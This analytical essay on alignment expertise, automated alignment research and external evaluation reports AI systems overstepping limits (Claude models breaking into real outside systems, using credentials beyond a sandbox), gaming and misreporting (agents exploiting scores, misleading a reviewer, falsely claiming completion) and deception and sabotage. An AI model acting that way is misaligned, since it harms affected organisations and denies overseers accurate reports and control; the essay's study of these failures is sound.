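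Anthropic's Mythos models are a more telling case. In June 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as "very low". In early August the UK institute reported on a hacking exercise it had given the model with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in 9 of 43 runs Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

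Anthropic had found similar trouble in its own records. A configuration mistake had left hacking exercises connected to the internet, and Claude models had broken into real outside systems that they took to be simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a fourth, which staff found while collecting transcripts for METR. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of alignment risk to "low".

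One of the best-staffed alignment teams in the industry had therefore been too confident about its own model. The next models were better on at least one measure. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released about five months later, did so in 3.1%.

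Anthropic can't have enlarged its alignment team enough in five months to explain a twelvefold drop, so the number of staff does not determine how a particular model turns out. What the staff worked on probably mattered more. After the incidents, they had a specific fault to look for, and leaders had a reason to want it fixed. This fits the leadership view, but someone also had to know how to fix it. Part of the drop may not be real, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic has said this makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

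Anthropic kept its risk rating for Mythos 5.2 at "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed, but complained that such ratings still come down to "vibes" once the company has gathered its data. He thought the resulting decisions were usually good. If so, the judgement of experienced people adds something to the test scores, though it can fail, as it did with the June rating of Mythos 5.

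OpenAI caught its problem earlier. Its safety staff did not prevent the deception that led the company to shelve GPT‑6.1 Astra, but their tests revealed it before release. It would be too harsh to count this as a failure of expertise, because a company with nobody to run or interpret the tests might have released the model to the public after the same training.

Expertise seems to help developers find and correct faults more than prevent them. Tests of released models capture only some of this benefit, because they exclude models that developers withheld. They also can't measure how much worse a released model would have been without the corrections made before release.

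### Whether the leaders have a sufficient method

Even a clear link between alignment staffing and model behaviour would not show that the best-staffed developers know how to align the systems they are trying to build. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation by saying that Coxon was right. In posts quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that they were not clearly on track to get one.

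His statement is useful evidence because he knows the company's unpublished work and had little to gain by criticizing it. But the 10% is his personal estimate, and people who choose to work on alignment are probably more worried than most. He was also talking about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), so his remarks don't show how well Anthropic can align the models it sells today.

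AEI is more hopeful. It argues that competition has pushed developers towards better alignment, and cites Petri results in which models improved substantially over 2025. Both positions can be correct, since a developer can keep reducing the faults it knows how to measure without having a method that will work on much more capable systems. UK AISI says that even for current systems, developers cannot guarantee intended behaviour and "alignment is not solved". In the winter 2025 index, the highest grade any company received for existential safety was a D.

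If Hubinger is right, a few companies have partial skill at alignment. Their staff can reduce familiar faults, find some unfamiliar ones and often correct them, but they have no finished solution that a lagging developer could copy or acquire by hiring them. A developer whose agent helps to hide evidence in nearly every run would still benefit greatly from reducing that to one run in twenty. It would gain much less protection against a future system that can outwit its testers, because Anthropic does not yet know how to provide that protection either.

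## Whether AI systems can do the work of scarce alignment researchers

Since the leading developers have no finished method for alignment, some people hope that AI systems will find one. Fortune (2026) describes this hope in a report on OpenAI's efforts to have AI models design and build their successors with little human help. If AI can do alignment research, developers may also need fewer human alignment researchers, who are hard to hire.

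In automated alignment research, AI systems do most of the work. A person chooses a question and a measure of success. AI agents then read earlier papers, propose methods, write code, run experiments and use the scores to choose what to try next. At the end, people judge whether the best results are sound.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on a problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied in 2023: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by how much of the gap between the two models a method recovers:

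gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score the strong model gets when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and recovered 0.97. They used 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing. In a later study, Anthropic put the cost of its human researchers at $150 an hour. At that rate, two people working seven eight-hour days would cost $16,800. The agents were therefore no cheaper in total, but they did far more work for the money.

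The methods did not always work elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one, found on chat data, recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 in maths but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may not have been tested on a commercial model.

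The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Agents that had to predict whether code was correct ran it instead. They also found that they could learn the correct answer to a question by changing only that answer, resubmitting, and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

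### Repairing ten known faults

The agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* would be more directly useful to a lagging developer. They had to repair faults such as deception and sycophancy. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on each of ten faults in small open-weight models. Each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

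For each fault, the agents tried to improve several tests at once. Each test was scored by the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training had closed, and the overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that made no progress on one test would therefore score zero overall, which made it hard to succeed by exploiting a single test. On a further test that the agents never saw, their top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults.

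The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150.

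More surprisingly, human ideas did not help the agents. Runs that began from a researcher's idea did about as well as runs in which the agents chose their own direction. In the April experiment, by contrast, giving each agent a different starting point had helped a great deal. The newer model may need less guidance, but the tasks also differed, and the April starting points were only vague suggestions.

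In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on Petri audits of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. The best attempt used about 2,400 examples, while one well-known public recipe uses roughly 300,000. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and the agents were working to improve the same score that the researchers reported.

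Cheating was rarer this time, at 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI reran an unchanged model to get a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved each method. Claude Opus 4.8 was also the reviewer and the model that later confirmed suspected cheating, so the true number could be higher if it tends to overlook its own cheating.

### Everyday research at OpenAI

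OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's figures on its staff's use of agents cover AI research of every kind. By mid-August, its agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

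People still set priorities, decided which results to pursue, and often stepped in. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Newcomers usually get this kind of practical advice from experienced colleagues, so agents may already be replacing some tacit knowledge.

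A follow-up that OpenAI published in November showed that the agents' abilities are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running a finished model). These figures are averages over whatever work staff gave them, so they are harder to interpret than results from a controlled experiment.

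### How much faster a team could work

Suppose that AI can do 80% of a project 20 times faster, and that people must do the remaining 20% at their usual speed. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/20) = 1 / 0.24 ≈ 4.2

Ten researchers would do the work of about 42. A developer with no researchers still could not finish the project, because it would have no one to do the human part. The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how much work is left for people.

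| Share of the project left to people | Speed-up | Ten researchers do the work of | Two researchers do the work of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.3 | 23 | 5 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 42 | 8 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 69 | 14 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 103 | 21 |

With a human share of 20%, even infinitely fast AI would give a speed-up of only 5. Halving the human share to 10% gives a larger speed-up without making the AI any faster. When the human share is 20%, the human part also rises from 20% of the total time to 83% (0.2 / 0.24). OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks in its own research.

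A developer with ten researchers stays five times ahead of one with two in every row of the table, and the absolute gap between them grows. If the human share fell to zero, the number of researchers would stop mattering, and the developer with more computing power would probably get ahead.

The formula leaves out computing power and human review. Doing the work of 42 researchers takes enough chips to run 42 researchers' experiments. People also have to check what the agents produce, and if checking adds 10% of the original project's time, the speed-up falls from 4.2 to about 2.9.

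### An end to the shortage, or a bigger lead

One prediction is that automation will end the shortage of alignment researchers, because anyone can rent a strong model. The code for both of Anthropic's experiments is public, and $18,000 is a little more than two months of one MATS fellow's computing allowance. Developers that cannot or will not rent from a rival can use open-weight models such as GLM‑5.2, which are months behind.

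A lagging developer could use such agents on its own model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes trials on two larger open-weight models, the bigger with 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Twelve agents worked on each model for a week and reduced all ten faults together. Agents like these could do much of the trial and error that Reflection's staff did by hand when they adapted published methods to Beam.

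The opposite prediction is that automation will deepen concentration. Mink points out in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that leading developers get powerful models early, so they have time to build research around them, and can afford to use them on a large scale. A MATS fellow's monthly computing allowance would last one of OpenAI's heaviest users little more than a day. OpenAI presumably also pays less than the public price to run its own models.

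A six-month delay matters more when agents are improving quickly, as OpenAI's were between January and July 2026. If the leaders use their best unreleased models to build still better ones, the delay could grow. But a company that trains large models can easily afford experiments like Anthropic's, and older agents can already repair familiar faults. Such a company would have the most trouble hiring people who can tell whether the results are right.

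### What can be checked without an expert

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks have a clear test of success, such as whether a mathematical proof is valid, while fuzzy tasks don't. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as deciding whether a picture shows a bus. The difficult cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is unreliable.

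Many alignment questions can't be tested directly, because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers have to test something else, such as a weaker model or an invented scenario, and then judge what the result implies. For example, an AI agent can raise a model's honesty score, but someone still has to decide how well that score predicts the model's behavior when it has real power.

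Combining many results into a single judgement about safety is also difficult. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong only once in 100,000 cases (0.1^5). But if all five depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all fail when it is false, the chance is at least one in 20. Agents built from the same model and trained on the same data are likely to share such assumptions. The overall conclusion could therefore be badly wrong even if the uncertainty reported in each study is correct.

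Bowkis and colleagues expect people to find errors in AI research harder to spot than errors in human research. Training a model to win human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes a person would not think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Current models already misreport their work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT‑5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time.

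Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people still catch many of these errors easily, and their argument is mainly about much more capable systems. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than devising them would have taken, so for now one expert could supervise more research than before.

Experts are increasingly left with the work of designing tests. Wen and colleagues say this is replacing proposing and trying out ideas as the main bottleneck. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that build benchmarks and found that people still played a pivotal part, especially in coming up with ideas. It also found that agents were not good enough at locating cheating within a piece of research. This fits with the finding that human ideas did not help agents repair known faults, since in that experiment people had already chosen and validated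 the tests.

The prediction that automation will ease the shortage therefore looks right for familiar faults. Once a good test exists, other developers can run agents against it without hiring the person who built it. But a fault that nobody has noticed has no test, so agents have no result to improve. Faults that appear only after days of work are also harder to automate, because an agent that can try hundreds of half-hour experiments can try very few long ones. With automation, a lagging developer needs fewer people for routine repairs but depends more on the few who can find new faults and judge whether a model is ready for release.

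That could change if AI learned to do the judging. One approach is to train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. Another is to break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check. Anthropic hopes better ways of learning from a weak teacher will help, but Bowkis and colleagues say existing schemes for breaking up judgements don't deal adequately with shared errors.

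### The case for starting outside the companies

Some people argue that independent groups should automate their own safety research early, without waiting for the developers. In one online discussion, an advocate said the companies would probably not put much effort into automating outsiders' research. The advocate said publicly available models were already good enough to start with, but building the surrounding software would be slow and might take more than two years. A group that had built it could then plug in each new model as it came out. The advocate thought donors, governments and cloud companies could together provide several million dollars' worth of extra computing.

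That sum is realistic for a modest effort. An institute with 31 staff, like METR, would spend about $4.7 million a year (31 staff × $600 a day × 250 days) if each person used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher. It would spend about $54 million if each used as much as researchers in OpenAI's top tenth, and few non-profits could raise that much.

The claim about software is less convincing, because Wen and colleagues found that their agents did better with less imposed structure, and they released their set-up for others to use. Institutes may still need time to learn which of their questions they can measure with a trustworthy score.

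A sceptic in the same discussion thought people who wanted to do this work should first try to join a developer's safety team, because they would need frontier models and a lot of computing power. Outsiders have since gained a little more access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with access to a secure environment on its premises. This should help independent experts check OpenAI's work, but it does not give the institutes unreleased models for their own research.

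## Whether alignment researchers should gather at one developer or spread out

If automation makes developers depend more on the few people who can find new faults, it matters more where those people work. Many of them have chosen Anthropic. In about 2024 Mark Xu, who worked at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, argued in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* that too many had gone there and that more should consider Google DeepMind. The replies to his short post cover much of the dispute.

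### The case for gathering

According to one reply, putting many strong safety researchers in one place has "compounding returns" because they can learn from one another and criticise one another's work. This would make sense if much of their skill is tacit, since a newcomer to a large team could learn it from several colleagues, which the only alignment researcher at another company could not do.

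Research is also more likely to be used at a company with a strong safety culture, where staff expect a safety concern to change a decision. The same commenter guessed that Anthropic gave its safety teams more computing power per researcher than Google DeepMind did, but was not sure.

Another commenter thought one good developer might be worth more than several weak teams. This person had spent at least tens of hours learning about the cultures of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and trying to influence them. Anthropic's culture seemed not yet good enough but fixable, and Google DeepMind's seemed beyond repair, so the commenter thought the best hope was to make Anthropic "the one actually good scaling lab" (roughly, a frontier developer). To meet that standard, Anthropic would have to explain publicly why preventing an AI catastrophe is hard, and plan to call for a global shutdown of 20 years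 or more in at least some circumstances.

The commenter found it hard to say why having one good developer would help the world. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls his answer a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that rivals can adopt safety methods once a careful company publishes them, and that such a company attracts talent, which puts pressure on the others. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Almost every time, he says, those companies then take more interest in the practice. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

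Amodei is judging his own strategy, and he does not name the practices that spread this way. His account also assumes that recruits had offers from elsewhere. But Xu had heard secondhand that many safety researchers joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind, which would mean they had no rival offer to turn down.

### Xu's case for Google DeepMind

Xu thought Google DeepMind might well build the most capable models, because it had plenty of talent and its parent company owned many computers. Anthropic rented its computers, and he worried that a supplier such as Amazon might start a competing project and stop renting them out. No supplier has done this in a way that kept Anthropic from training frontier models.

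Xu also suspected that comfort was distorting people's choices about where to work. Anthropic's safety culture makes it a more pleasant place for safety researchers, but they may be more useful elsewhere. Location had been another reason to prefer Anthropic, but Google DeepMind had recently weakened it by starting a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area. Xu accepted that a researcher at Google DeepMind would face more politics and bureaucracy and might get less done. He thought this mattered most for people whose impact comes mainly from their research, and he doubted that there were many such people.

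The commenter who had raised compounding returns disagreed, and thought research output probably mattered most. Anthropic might be the better choice even for someone seeking influence, because a smaller company is easier to change. Someone else pointed out that a good paper is just as useful whichever company publishes it.

Google DeepMind had defenders too. One said that it had thought more than Anthropic about international coordination, and that its head, Demis Hassabis, supported a "CERN for AI", a shared international laboratory like the one for particle physics in Geneva. This person added that it was unclear how much Hassabis's opinion counted, because Google ultimately controls Google DeepMind. Two members of Google DeepMind's alignment staff used the thread to invite applications.

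Researchers do not seem to have taken Xu's advice, since far more of the later recorded moves were from Google DeepMind to Anthropic than the reverse. Tests from 2026 can support either side. Gemini 3.1 Pro often secretly sabotaged an experiment, so Google had plenty for alignment researchers to fix. But Google DeepMind already had one of the larger safety teams, and a few more people might not have prevented the sabotage.

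### O-rings and Swiss cheese

One reply said the answer depends on whether safety at a company is "more of an O-ring process or a swiss-cheese process".

An O-ring is a rubber seal. One failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and destroyed it, although almost everything else on board was working. The economist Michael Kremer later used the name for any process in which one weak part ruins the whole. If three parts all have to work, and they do so with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the chance of success is

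0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081

or about 8%. Making one of the good parts perfect raises this only to 9%. Raising the weak part to 0.9 brings it to 73%.

In a Swiss-cheese process, each safeguard is like a slice of cheese with holes in it, and a failure gets through only where the holes in every slice line up. Suppose the same three parts are now layers, which catch 90%, 90% and 10% of failures independently of one another. The share that gets past all three is

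0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009

or about 1%. The poor layer does little, but it does no damage either.

If safety inside a company is an O-ring process, in which one weak part can ruin the whole, a brilliant researcher working for careless leaders achieves almost nothing, and strong researchers should go where everything else is strong. If it is more like the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of protection can catch failures the others miss, even a small team helps. Buck Shlegeris's essay on ten people in a careless company takes roughly this second position. But the layers have to fail in different ways, and safety researchers who trained together may share blind spots.

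How many developers have to succeed also matters. In an example with invented scores, two researchers score 0.9 and 0.5, two companies have the same scores, and the chance that a company's model is safe is the company's score times its researcher's.

| Arrangement | Each company's chance | At least one succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong researcher at strong company | 0.81 and 0.25 | 86% | 20% |
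| Strong researcher at weak company | 0.45 and 0.45 | 70% | 20% |

Someone who thinks one good developer is enough should therefore want the best alignment researchers at the best company. If a single failure anywhere could be disastrous, this argument favors neither arrangement, and the case for spreading out has to rest on something else, such as diminishing returns from adding researchers to one company.

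### Moving ten people

Another illustration, again with invented numbers, adds diminishing returns. Let the risk that a developer's model fails badly be

risk = 0.2 / (1 + n/10)

where n is the number of alignment staff. With nobody, the risk is 20%. Ten people halve it to 10%, and a hundred bring it down to about 1.8%.

Suppose developer A has 100 alignment staff and a 1.8% risk of failure, while developer B has no alignment staff and a 20% risk. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one is about 21%. If ten people move from A to B, A's risk rises to 2%, B's falls to 10%, and the chance of at least one failure drops to about 12%.

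The gain depends on B's new team having an effect. The third column of the table covers the case where a team has no effect until it has 50 people, and the last covers the case where B's leaders ignore their team whatever its size.

| Staff at A and B | Everyone helps | Teams under 50 have no effect | B ignores its team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 90 and 10 | 12% | 22% | 22% |
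| 50 and 50 | 7% | 7% | 23% |

If a team needs 50 people to be effective, moving ten researchers to developer B makes things very slightly worse. Only an exactly even split helps, because any other split leaves one developer with fewer than 50. If B ignores its team, every move does harm.

But that would be true only if B were very unresponsive. In the first version of the example, the move would be worthwhile even if the ten people were only about 1% as effective at B as the formula assumes, because A loses little when they leave. The formula assumes this loss is small. Anyone who believes in compounding returns would reject that assumption, since on their view the last ten people to join A might contribute more than the first ten.

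Xu's own case involves Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had 40 and 30 technical safety staff in McAleese's 2025 count. By the formula, moving five people from Anthropic to Google DeepMind would even up the teams but lower the combined risk only from 8.8% to 8.7%. Moving the same five to a company with two, roughly the figure reported for xAI, would lower the combined risk for Anthropic and that company from 20% to about 16%. Diminishing returns are therefore a better argument for joining xAI than for joining Google DeepMind. However, former employees' accounts suggest that xAI's leaders might ignore the newcomers.

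### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic anyway

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced this choice himself. In November 2025 he left the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for Anthropic, to help design Claude's character and constitution. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he discusses the complaint that Anthropic absorbs too much of the field's talent. The same concern motivates the estimate that 55% of one community's talent works there.

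He lists several worries about gathering researchers at one developer. People who work together may come to think alike. Others in the field may hesitate to criticise a company where their friends work, or where they hope to work. Working there may carry status. Some of the staff might be more useful elsewhere, and if Anthropic went wrong, too much of the field would go wrong with it. Anthropic's overconfident first rating of Mythos 5 gives this last worry some support.

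Carlsmith calls the concern real and says it should make people think hard about non-profits, governments and other companies. He replies that the particular job he wanted was notably better for him at Anthropic, and that having more colleagues with the same focus has some benefit. Beyond that, he says he is "mostly just biting the bullet".

This is a reasonable defence of one person's decision, because few companies let a philosopher help write the document that shapes their main model. The defence does less to answer the complaint about the field, since most people Anthropic hires can probably name something about their job that no other employer offers. They could all be right, and there could still be too many of them in one place. The defence is also weaker for someone whose skills would transfer easily, such as a researcher who designs tests for deception.

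Carlsmith negotiated terms before he joined Anthropic to reduce the risk of being silenced. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can publish on anything else if he makes clear that he is speaking for himself. He still expects some informal pressure, and says that being unable to write as he wants would be a strong reason to leave. A junior recruit may not be able to get the same terms.

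### Working outside the companies

Xu thought the choice between Anthropic and Google DeepMind probably mattered less than whether to work at a frontier developer at all. He acknowledged that a job at a developer can help a researcher's career, but warned that the public might later see people who took one as "corrupted". He compared them with someone who joins an oil company to cut its emissions and loses climate campaigners' trust. A commenter replied that Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had all left developers for respected jobs in government or non-profits. Xu answered that he meant how people might react after an AI disaster, which cannot be judged from past careers.

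Another argument is that people who want to slow AI down may be more effective outside AI companies, which have strong reasons to resist limits on themselves. Carlsmith agrees that some restraint is extremely important, but thinks the time gained has to be used for safety research, and that developers can help by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation.

Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR, puts more weight on what the public can see. He argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, even those whose staff are frightened by what they are building. Many of his former colleagues feel trapped, because less careful people would take over if their company stopped, but they may take part in enormous harm if it continues. He says that even holding progress to its present pace could be a win, and he is optimistic about the technical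 means of doing so. But the political will is missing, and companies lack legal protection from antitrust claims if they agree to hold back together.

Benton doubts that the political will can appear while nobody outside the companies can see the most advanced systems. A developer could lose control of its models without the public finding out. An independent evaluator can change that, and can affect the incentives of every company it examines, whereas a researcher inside Anthropic mainly improves Anthropic. Benton does not expect METR to manage this alone, and he also wants stricter reporting of accidents and near misses, and minimum standards for companies' safety plans.

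Outside teams can already examine several developers' models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments done in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic, and assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models done without the companies' involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, although companies have given it free use of their models. So one group of experts can examine a lagging developer's model without anyone changing jobs, but it cannot make the developer fix the problems it finds.

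Outsiders also see too little of what happens inside a developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models a company uses internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

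### Sharing expertise without moving people for good

The easiest way to share expertise is through exportable research, meaning safety work that another organisation can adopt with little effort, such as the free testing tools Petri and Inspect. In the two-developer illustration, suppose that A keeps all 100 of its staff but publishes enough to give B a tenth of the benefit of having them. B is then in the same position as if it had ten people, and the chance of at least one failure is about 12%, the same as when ten people move. This benefit depends on B using what A publishes, and published methods work best on faults that researchers already understand.

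A secondment lends an employee to another organisation for a fixed time. It could help pass on the judgement that papers leave out, much as visits did for the laser builders. No frontier developer seems to have publicly lent alignment staff to a rival, presumably because the staff could expose each company's secrets to the other.

Goodfire's new arrangement with OpenAI may come closest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside the company, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training. He thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement brings outside skill into a developer, although OpenAI is not the developer that needs it most.

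Embedded evaluators also work inside a company, but their job is to check it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, so they cannot own Anthropic shares. The team's six members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

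OpenAI's version is narrower. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive. The terms differ for each institute:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them.
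- Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests capture faults such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run.

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from the report, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was already saying by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable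 to reach a conclusion on its main questions.

Some critics think even full access would not be enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw, and is too close to the people it checks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its building also hosts some of them. These ties exist because few people can audit a frontier developer, and most of them come from the same small field as the people they audit. Stricter independence rules would exclude some of the best qualified auditors.

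Embedding is also a limited way to spread expertise. METR's staff will learn how two leading developers test their models, which should help them ask better questions elsewhere, but confidentiality will stop them from sharing much of the detail. None of these placements is at a lagging developer.

### A standards body run by the companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that could turn some of this experience into rules. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American standards body for frontier AI like FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance site. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)).

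Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

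SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, and decide who is qualified to audit a developer. It would also spell out what companies must do to keep their existing voluntary safety promises. A detailed standard could supply some of the judgement that an inexperienced developer lacks, such as which faults to test for before a launch.

SAFA, the AI safety organisation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up, may not reach the developers that would gain most from it. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, says the first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry also worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and make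 it hard for some competitors, especially developers of open models, to help set the standards. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the government's testing centre.

The new body's possible scientific advisers included Barnes and Christiano, so it would draw on the same few experts as everyone else. Some of the people being considered for its senior posts had not yet been approached. As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a list of members or any enforcement powers.
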